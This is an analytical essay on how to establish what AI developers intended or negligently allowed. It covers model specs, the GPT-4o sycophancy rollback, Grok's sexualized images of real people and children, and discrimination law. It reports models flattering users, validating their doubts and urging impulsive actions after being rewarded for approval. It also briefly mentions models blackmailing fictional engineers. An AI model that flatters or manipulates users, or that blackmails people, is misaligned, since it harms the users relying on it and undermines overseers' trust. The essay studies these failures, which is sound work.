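Leaked rulebooks are rare. Willison (2025), in *15th August 2025*, called documents like Meta's "some of the best documentation out there" on how these systems can be expected to behave, and wished AI companies were more open about such decisions. Some companies publish a model specification, a statement of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI released its first Model Spec in May 2024, and Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models in January 2026.

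An observer can use a developer's published standard to judge whether a model's behavior follows the developer's policy or departs from it. If the standard calls for the behavior, it is a declared aim, and critics can dispute the aim itself. If the standard forbids the behavior, the developer either failed to achieve what it declared or never seriously tried. For example, the Model Spec of February 2025 told models to take an objective point of view by default, so a one-sided political answer from a model trained under that version is a departure. The same version also told models not to be sycophantic, about two months before OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users.

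A critic who tests an older model against current guidance may find a violation of a rule that didn't exist when the developer trained it. OpenAI, for example, reorganized its guidance around five values and retired much of the detailed advice on style in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026. Some models may also fall outside a developer's published standard. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainstream, generally available models, but not every specialized one.

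How precisely the developer writes also matters. Violations of a flat prohibition are easy to spot. Anthropic's constitution has a short list of such prohibitions, but it mostly explains the company's reasons and relies on Claude's judgment. This may guide a model better, but it makes the document less useful as evidence, because many different answers could count as good judgment.

Researchers have begun testing models against these documents. *SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published guidelines. The researchers generated prompts for each statement, had the developers' own models judge the answers, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Using a developer's own model as the judge prevents the company from complaining that a rival misread its rules. But the judge may share the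 blind spots of the model it is judging and miss some failures.

Sometimes the specification itself is at fault. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a model had to choose between two legitimate values, such as a business's profits and fairness to its customers. Twelve leading models gave significantly different answers in more than 70,000 of these scenarios. Where the models disagreed strongly, the specifications tended to have problems, including contradictory principles and ambiguous wording. For instance, a rule to assume that users mean well can conflict with a rule against helping with something dangerous.

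When a developer's rules conflict, an answer can violate one rule because it obeys another. It would be misleading to call that answer either a departure from the developer's policy or an expression of it, because the developer hadn't decided which rule should take priority. A critic could fairly say the developer should have noticed the conflict, particularly after researchers had published examples.

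Even a clear standard shows only what the developer declared. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the spec. What a model learns depends on the examples and rewards in its training, which can favor something other than the declared standard. For example, OpenAI's scoring for a playful personality turned out to reward mentions of goblins. Meta's stated policy prohibited sexualizing children, but the examples it gave the people who trained its bots allowed romantic talk with children. When two documents conflict like this, the one the trainers used is better evidence of what the company trained the model to do.

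A company also risks little by publishing a neutral-sounding standard. A developer that secretly wanted a political slant would presumably promise objectivity too, so the promise is weak evidence of neutral intent. A declared aim that many customers dislike is more convincing. Gab's announcement that it built Arya on conservative principles is good evidence of what Gab wanted, even though the model still leaned left.

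### What silence means

Companies often decline to answer questions, and how much their silence proves depends on how likely an innocent company would have been to speak. Critics often treat silence as a confession, but lawyers routinely tell clients not to discuss a matter before a court, so silence during a lawsuit is usually weak evidence.

A developer's silence is stronger evidence when speaking would be easy and would help its case. If the edit history showed that someone had slipped the examples about children into Meta's standards after the approvals, releasing it would have supported Stone's account. Meta might still have had reasons to keep the history private, such as protecting an employee's name, so the lack of an explanation counts only mildly against that account.

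Missing documents raise a similar problem. New Mexico had strong reason to cite a damaging memo by Zuckerberg if it had one, so the lack of one in the January filing suggests that the state didn't have one then. But the state was also complaining that Meta had withheld records, and a chief executive can give an order in a meeting without writing it down. The absence would be more informative if an independent person had searched a complete set of files.

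### Who has to keep records, and who can reveal them

Outsiders learned about Meta's rules through a leak and about the arguments among its staff through a lawsuit. Neither happens reliably, so it matters whether the law requires developers to create and disclose such records routinely.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose their intent. Its rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025, require developers to document their main design choices, the reasons for them, and what they designed the model to optimize. These records should predate any particular scandal. Regulators can get them on request, but the public gets only a summary of the training content.

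California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents from retaliation for reporting a serious danger. But the law is about catastrophes, which it defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A rater who found a rule allowing bots to flirt with children, or an engineer who noticed that a model marked down disabled applicants, would probably have to rely on ordinary employment law.

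Court orders can add duties for a single company. Under the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's order, Meta must publicly file a compliance report twice a year for five years. These reports should show what Meta does about its chatbots from now on, but they won't reveal who wrote the earlier rules.

Wu proposes a more ambitious kind of record, an "ethnographic audit trail", in which an observer documents developers' daily work while they build a model. Between October and December 2023, Wu tried the method by attending meetings and interviewing staff at a foundation whose AI lab was building a system to summarize diplomatic conferences. Such notes could preserve the rejected alternatives that official documents leave out. This would be harder at a large AI company, which would have to let the observer in and might insist on controlling the notes. Staff who knew they were being observed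 might also have their most sensitive conversations elsewhere.

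## Deciding whether the developer knew or should have known

Whether a developer negligently permitted a behavior depends on five questions. Could a careful developer have foreseen this kind of harm when it released the model? What checks did similar companies normally run? What warnings had the developer received? What precaution was available, and how burdensome would it have been? What did the developer do once it clearly knew about the behavior?

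For all but the last question, the investigator should consider only what the developer could have known on the day of release. The industry's usual checks are a guide, but following them is not a complete defense, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company responsible for sending out boats without working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most other owners didn't supply radios either.

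### Weighing the cost of care against the risk

Hand is better known for a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. On this view, someone fails to take reasonable care by skipping a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the amount by which it would reduce the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss, including losses to other people. Suppose delaying a release would cost a developer $2 million and remove a 5% risk of a $100 million loss. P × L is then $5 million, so a careful developer would wait. If the delay only cut the risk from 5% to 4%, it would save $1 million on average and not be worth the cost.

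Developers seldom know P. In this example, delay is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%, so two honest engineers who estimate it at 1% and 5% would disagree about whether to wait. Suppose instead that the engineers think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The average risk is then 1.45% and the expected loss is $1.45 million, so the delay doesn't seem worthwhile. But a $100,000 test might reveal which estimate is right.

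| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Release without testing | $1.45 million |
| Delay without testing | $2 million |
| Test, then delay only if the risk is 10% | $0.75 million |

The last figure is the sum of the price of the test, a 10% chance of paying for the delay, and a 90% chance of accepting an average loss of $500,000. So a developer that is uncertain about a risk could be right not to delay a release and still be careless for not testing the model, if the test would have been cheap.

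Real losses are rarely so easy to value in money, and nobody can put a convincing figure on the harm done by a sexualized image of a child. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which disputed fact would change the verdict than for calculating the verdict.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter its users. The company published two accounts within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from May 2, added that some of the company's testers had been uneasy before the release.

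The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

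Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's prepared test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI released the model anyway because users had reacted well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

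The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it was validating their doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Accounts of the testers' warning differ. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes a version known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's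 tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. A specific warning about sycophancy gives a company much clearer notice than a feeling that something is off. The team's written comments from before April 24 would probably show which of these OpenAI received.

The argument that OpenAI was negligent starts with the missing test. Its Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic, so the company had identified this fault. It had also just added a reward for users' approval, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of approval. Waiting would have cost users little, because OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle". And ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a rare harm would reach many people. For example, if one user in 10,000 suffered $1,000 of harm, the total would be $50 million. A $2 million delay would then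 be worthwhile if it removed a risk of more than 4%. (Apart from the number of users, these figures are invented.)

In OpenAI's defense, it ran several kinds of checks, and most of the results were good. If its account of the testers is right, they gave it little specific to act on, and a company that stopped every release over a vague feeling would rarely release anything. The fault came from a combination of changes that had each passed when tested individually. OpenAI also reacted quickly, beginning the rollback three days after the rollout finished.

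Holding back an agreeable model also disappoints people who like it. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o altogether on February 13, 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among users, partly because they found the newer model cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate, still used GPT-4o every day. Their attachment could count as a benefit of the model or as a sign of the emotional reliance that worried its critics.

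Leaving out a test for sycophancy looks careless. OpenAI was already adding one to its release process by May 2, so adding it earlier would probably have taken modest effort. Judging the decision to release is harder because it depends on what the testers told management. If The Decoder's version is right, managers knew the model was sycophantic and chose it because people kept coming back to it. The flattery would then be at least a foreseen side effect, and a means of retaining users if managers thought it brought them back.

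### Grok's sexualized images of real people

In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, letting users alter photos from other people's posts and share the results there. People soon used the tools to undress women and children in photos without their consent.

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Someone who worked on Grok's image generator had often seen requests to "undress" a person since the spring, and estimated that the generator complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post on X about such edits got more than 27 million views. X's filters mostly looked for copies of known illegal images, so they would not automatically catch a newly edited photo.

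xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and safety staff at X had trouble finding out whom to contact there. Three senior employees responsible for safety and model behavior announced that they were leaving in early December. Much of this comes from former employees, some of them anonymous, and outsiders can't check the 90% estimate. But the June post was public, so the company had at least one warning that doesn't depend on their word.

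The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that two later lawsuits attribute the same total to an eight-day period. The nonprofit's figure of one image of a child every 41 seconds matches eleven days, because 23,000 images over eight days would be one every 30 seconds.

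By January 2 France had called some of the images "clearly illegal", and Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted that the images apparently broke Grok's own acceptable use policy. The same day, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported finding no official acknowledgment from xAI. Grok wrote an "apology" that admitted "a failure in safeguards", but only because a user asked for one, so it isn't evidence of what the company knew. X's safety account did warn of consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

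*Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) and other reports described complaints from governments around the world. As these reports came out, the company tightened its rules, first by limiting image generation to paid accounts. Then, in mid-January, X announced that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app.

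Nine reporters tested the new limits for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) by uploading photos of themselves and asking Grok to sexualize them, sometimes adding that the person in the picture did not consent. Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*. X was introducing the limits on those same days, so a later test would be better evidence that they had failed. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* adds that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in such large numbers.

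Devdiscourse's *Controversy Over Elon Musk's Grok* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Meta's AI declined similar requests. This matters for judging reasonable care because it shows that a precaution existed and competitors used it. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the biggest AI companies have typically set strict limits on making or editing images of people.

The precaution might have made Grok somewhat less popular. Its average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December, though some of that growth may have come from the publicity or from a new model. But losing customers who wanted to undress strangers in photos is a burden that deserves little weight.

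xAI mostly blames users. Musk said in January that he was not aware of any naked underage images from Grok, and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts sometimes had unexpected results. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July the company sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualized images of adults and children. Some people surely worked around the safeguards, but asking a chatbot to undress someone is hardly hacking, and a company that has seen many such requests should expect more.

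If the Post's sources are right, xAI and X were at least negligent. Whether they intended the images depends on the kind of image. xAI clearly wanted Grok to produce some sexual content, since it warned staff that they would work with such material and instructed an AI companion to be "always a little horny". Musk's stated rule, however, allowed nudity only for "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". There is some evidence, including the limits on the new rules, that the company accepted sexual images of real adults. None of these accounts shows anyone at xAI aiming to produce images of children.

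### Where the Grok cases stand

None of the main cases had been decided by early December 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom decided on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, and announced two weeks later that it would test Grok on X using its own accounts. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) shows that Ofcom narrowed the case on October 14 to focus on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom has not issued a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

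On January 26, the European Commission announced a separate investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its platform, and whether it submitted a risk report beforehand (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says that X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". According to Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*, French authorities also searched X's Paris offices on February 3.

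Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI on November 23. Virginia's complaint alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", meant to win users for a lagging product. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* accuses the company of "knowingly failing to protect" people. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both suits were unresolved on December 2, and that the platform's safety team says users deliberately got around X's protections.

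Women whom Grok users depicted in sexual situations have also filed a proposed class action. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause it or move it to Texas. xAI failed to block a Minnesota law, in force since August 1, that bans apps for making such images, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. The first ruling was about procedure and the second was about a new law, so neither is evidence of what xAI knew in December 2025.

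### What continued behavior proves

An emergent behavior can become a negligently permitted one once the developer has clear notice of it, because the developer no longer has to guess whether the harm can happen. After that, the developer needs a separate justification for each decision to keep the product running. The period after notice lasted a day or two for GPT-4o and, if the Post's sources are right about the warnings in 2025, months for Grok.

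A fault that persists is stronger evidence that the developer doesn't care about it when the fault is easy to fix. Suppose 90% of companies that don't care about a fault still have it after six months. If the fix is easy and only 5% of companies that try to fix the fault still have it by then, its persistence multiplies the odds that a company doesn't care by 18. If the fix is hard and 75% of the companies that try still have the fault, its persistence multiplies those odds by only 1.2.

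Grok's regional limits are good evidence that its developer accepted the behavior, because a company that blocks an image only where it is illegal has decided to allow it elsewhere. Technical difficulty doesn't explain that rule. The Post found that Americans could still make images of real people in revealing clothing in the Grok app after the announcement. The restriction to paid accounts is more ambiguous. Critics said it made money from abuse, but payment details also make abusers easier to identify, so it could have been a stopgap.

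Other evidence is consistent with a problem that was hard to fix. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test in which a reporter at The Verge found that Grok still readily undressed men, including on a website that required no account. Whoever wrote the new safeguards may have had only the complaints about women in mind. Virginia says its investigators got inconsistent results shortly before it sued, as they would with an imperfect filter. A system with no filter would probably comply most of the time. Anthropic's first attempt to stop its models from blackmailing fictional engineers also left much of the behavior in place, even though the company was plainly trying to stop it.

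But a developer that can't repair a feature can often turn it off. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people within days of complaints in 2024, and OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o. The difficulty of a repair explains why a model still misbehaves, but not why the company still offers the feature. (Sometimes withdrawing it would do more harm than the fault, but that is hard to argue for a tool that undresses strangers.)

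A company's own risk reports can also prove that it knew of a risk. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission says Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, yet the risk remained largely unchanged over four annual reports. Scammers adapt, so the unchanged risk doesn't by itself show that Meta accepted the scams. The Commission's stronger point is that Meta failed to put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that posted such advertisements in bulk. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still reply.

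X's reports, by contrast, don't mention Grok, so they can't show that X knew of the risk. But the test also covers what X should have known, because otherwise a company could protect itself by never looking for risks. Leaving a widely used image editor out of a risk report may itself be careless.

### Hindsight and the claim that everything was foreseeable

People who know an outcome tend to think it was predictable. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked one group whether a city should take precautions against a flood. They told a second group that the city had taken no precautions and a flood had happened, and asked whether the city had been negligent. Both groups had parallel evidence about the risk. Three quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions, but most of the second group found the city negligent.

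The same bias could make the GPT-4o testers' unease seem more ominous than it was. OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The testers' feeling that something was slightly off was a real warning if they had it only about the April 2025 update, but weak evidence of a problem if they had it about every update. An investigator should therefore ask for the testers' comments on the updates that went well too. The investigator could also show the pre-release records to experts who don't know the outcome and ask whether they would have released the model.

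A related objection is that researchers have published so many ways for models to go wrong that a critic can call almost any failure foreseeable. For instance, since the discovery of emergent misalignment, a critic could say that any narrow training might produce hostile answers on other subjects. If that were enough for negligence, hardly any failure would count as emergent, and we could learn nothing from the verdict about how careful the developer had been.

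A paper showing that a behavior is possible does not by itself give a developer reason to act. The Hand formula requires a probability, and a paper showing that something happened once in a small model may give only a vague idea of how likely it is in a product. Research matters more when it concerns the same training method, when other researchers have reproduced it on similar models, and when it includes a test that the developer could run cheaply. A warning from the developer's own staff about its own product usually matters more than any of these.

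The answer also depends on how broadly someone describes the harm. OpenAI knew that rewards can have unexpected effects, so it could foresee that training a playful personality might produce some odd habit, though it could hardly have foreseen that the habit would involve goblins. A fair description doesn't require the developer to foresee the exact form of the harm, but it is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "Something might go wrong" is too vague because no one could work out from it what to test. "Rewarding approval may make the model flatter people" is specific enough, and so is "an image editor on a social network may undress the people in its photos".

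## What each forum requires to be proved

A company can lose in one court, win in another and still look bad in a newspaper on the same evidence, because some forums judge what the company wanted and others only what happened. Suppose a company sells software that screens résumés. The software passes 45% of White applicants to the next round, but only 30% of Black applicants with similar qualifications. Two weeks before releasing the latest update, the company found the gap in its own test. A manager skipped the usual review to meet a customer's deadline and wrote to the team, "Known gap. Ship now, fix in spring." That may well be negligent, but it isn't enough to prove intentional discrimination.

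### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The US Constitution forbids governments to discriminate on purpose, but it usually allows a neutral policy that happens to hurt one group more. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court listed kinds of evidence that can reveal a discriminatory purpose nobody admits to. A Chicago suburb with 64,000 residents, 27 of them Black, had refused to rezone land for low- and moderate-income housing. Race did not have to be the only motive, but the Court found too little evidence that it was one. Some courts have since used the list in lawsuits under statutes that bind private companies. The table applies it to the screening company, with a few more invented facts.

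| Factor | What the company's records show | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal effect | 30% of Black applicants pass, against 45% of White applicants | A reason to investigate, but seldom proof of purpose |
| Historical background | An earlier version had a similar gap, which the company closed after a complaint | The company knew how to fix the gap, and once chose to |
| Sequence of events | The gap returned after engineers retrained the tool on a big customer's past hires | The tool may have copied the customer's habits |
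| Departure from procedure | A manager skipped the required review | Suspicious, though the deadline could explain it |
| Departure from usual standards | The company had held back every earlier update with a gap this large | More suspicious, but the deadline could explain this too |
| Statements at the time | "Known gap. Ship now, fix in spring." | Proof of knowledge, but a plan to fix the gap counts against wanting it |

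These records show that the company knew about the gap and released the tool anyway. Under *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), that isn't enough to prove a discriminatory purpose, which means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute preference for many state jobs, and over 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney got the second-highest score on one exam but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. Legislators must have known that the rule would hurt women, but the Court upheld it.

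*Feeney* therefore excludes what earlier sections called a foreseen side effect. The manager's message fits "in spite of" almost perfectly. If the manager had instead written that the customer liked the update because it sent fewer Black candidates, the gap would be a means of pleasing the customer, and the manager would have acted because of race even without personal prejudice.

Other areas of law define intent more broadly. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a woman fell when a five-year-old boy moved a chair she was about to sit in. Washington's Supreme Court said the boy could be liable for battery, an intentional wrong, if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit there. He didn't need to want her to fall. By that standard, knowing that the tool would turn away more Black applicants might count as intending it.

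American employment law also has a test that does not require proof of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more than another. The screening tool passes Black applicants at two thirds the rate of White applicants, and federal agencies treat a ratio under four fifths as a rough warning sign. An employer using the tool would have to show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, an applicant could win by identifying an equally useful alternative, perhaps the tool's earlier version, that has a smaller gap and that the employer refused to adopt. So the claim that fails under *Feeney* could succeed under this test without the manager's message.

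### Mobley v. Workday

A real case has divided in much the same way. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and, by his account, got none of them. He sued Workday, which argued that it was only a software vendor.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed. At that stage she had to accept his allegations as true. He alleged that employers in many industries had rejected him, including one that was already using him as a contractor in a similar role, and that one rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin found it plausible that Workday's software was rejecting him automatically based on something other than his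 qualifications.

But Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had intentionally discriminated by race and age. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, and Lin answered that awareness alone doesn't establish intent. She said he could ask to restore these claims if Workday's records revealed a discriminatory purpose.

The plaintiff cannot get some of the most useful records. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias tests, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. But she ordered Workday to hand over demographic reports on its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire, so those reports could show what it knew about possible disparities. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood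 advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing so that the results stay privileged. If many companies follow this advice, we will be able to infer little about what a developer knew from the absence of a damaging test in the court file.

The case has grown since 2024. Lin allowed claims under California law in June 2026, and in July she refused Workday an early appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject nationwide classes that might include millions of applicants. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

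Workday's new arguments are mostly about causation. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the applicants who joined the case, and that their expert declined to say what caused the rejections. It adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak because it doesn't use rejection rates. Most applications end in rejection or silence everywhere, so applicants could report the same outcomes even if the features made rejection much more likely.

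Who brings a case can matter as much as the legal test. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases lower priority, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close all such investigations. Maatman and colleagues stress that the law hasn't changed and that applicants can still sue. A federal investigator would now want evidence that the invented screening company intended to discriminate, while a rejected applicant could sue using the pass rates as evidence.

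### Rules written for AI

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the Act, a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. The screening company's pass rates would therefore not be enough, and its manager's message might not be either. But the state attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, can demand information about a system's purpose, training data and known limitations, so an investigation could still find stronger evidence of intent.

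For child sexual abuse images and certain sexual deepfakes, the Texas law requires even more. It applies to a developer that made or distributed a system with the "sole intent" of producing them. A general image editor such as Grok's has many other uses, so this provision would hardly ever reach it, however many warnings the company ignored. (Other laws against such images may still apply.)

A July 2025 federal order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, also refers to intent, but it covers only language models that federal agencies buy. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In guidance that December, the White House budget office told agencies to put the order's principles into contracts and to obtain documents such as acceptable use policies and model cards, which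 describe how a model works and where it fails.

The word "intentionally" seems to excuse a political lean that a developer failed to remove. Images like those Gemini drew in 2024, including Vikings of the wrong race, are a harder case, and the order uses them as an example of what it is meant to prevent. Google admitted that it tuned Gemini to show a variety of people, but not that it wanted the Vikings. Whether Google broke such a rule would depend on whether a preference for variety counts as an ideological judgment, and evidence about its motives can't settle that. The order also requires models to be truthful, regardless of intent, so an agency could object to the Vikings as inaccurate without proving anything about Google's motives.

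The exception for judgments that users can see treats openness as a partial defense. In *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, Emory and Grossman (2026) use two identical weighted dice to explain why openness might matter. A gambler secretly uses one to cheat. Students make the other for a class contest in which their teacher has told them to roll as many sixes as they can by any creative method. Testing the dice would not show which one was used to cheat. A chatbot that Gab advertises as conservative is closer to the students' die than a chatbot with the same slant whose maker calls it neutral.

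Unlike Texas's law, Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination whether or not they intended any. A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the state replaced the law in May. The new version drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and takes effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

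Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a developer to tell the businesses that use its tool about the tool's intended uses, the types of data behind it, and its known limitations and risks. The developer must also keep records, including change logs, for at least three years. If the tool influences an employer's decision to reject a job applicant, for example, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can ask for a human to reconsider, where that is commercially reasonable.

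These duties apply even without intent to discriminate. The screening company would probably have to tell its customers about the gap because its manager knew of it. But the duty covers only *known* risks, so a company that never ran the test would have less to disclose. The law leaves existing discrimination law in place and lets courts divide fault between a developer and its customers. It also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that the law exempts many industries and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

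European law relies much less on intent. EU equality directives prohibit neutral practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. In *Dekker* (1990), where an employer refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant, the EU's top court held that a victim of discrimination doesn't have to prove fault. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems that have the objective *or the effect* of distorting people's behavior and causing significant harm. Under new product liability rules, which cover software that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, an injured person must prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not carelessness. Those rules cover injuries and damaged property, so a rejected job applicant would still have to rely on equality law.

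### Whose intent counts as the company's

When an employee, a team and a chief executive want different things, courts need a rule for deciding what the company wanted. English criminal courts traditionally looked at what its most senior people did and intended. In *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1971), a shop charged full price for washing powder that it had advertised at a discount. The House of Lords ruled that the shop's manager, who had failed to check, was not the company's "directing mind", so his failure was not Tesco's. Under American federal criminal law, a company can be guilty of a crime committed by an employee of any rank who was doing their job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee was disobeying instructions.

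Under American employment law, an employer can be liable for discrimination even when the person who made the final decision was unbiased. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors hostile to Vincent Staub's service in the Army Reserve gave him a disciplinary warning, and an executive who did not share their hostility relied on it to fire him. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable if a supervisor had meant to get Staub fired and the warning helped to cause it. By analogy, if the head of a training team picks examples to lower older applicants' scores, and a chief executive releases the model without knowing this, the company could still be liable for intentional discrimination. The Court did not decide whether an employer is liable when the biased person is a coworker rather than a supervisor, and a contractor who rates a model's answers is probably more like a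 coworker.

A gap in liability can also arise when one company sells a tool and another uses it. At a hearing in *Mobley*, Lin imagined a vendor that knows its tool rejects every graduate of a historically Black college, while the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer to know. Lin pointed out that nobody would then be liable. She held that a vendor can count as the employer's agent when it takes over a job such as rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet vendor would not be an agent, even if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out applicants over forty.

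To decide what a company knew, courts sometimes combine what different employees knew, as a federal appeals court allowed in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). So if one engineer knows that the screening tool favors the customer's past hires and another knows that those hires were nearly all White, a court might treat the company as knowing both. Purposes are harder to combine, because if each engineer wanted only an accurate tool, adding their purposes together doesn't produce an intent to exclude anyone.

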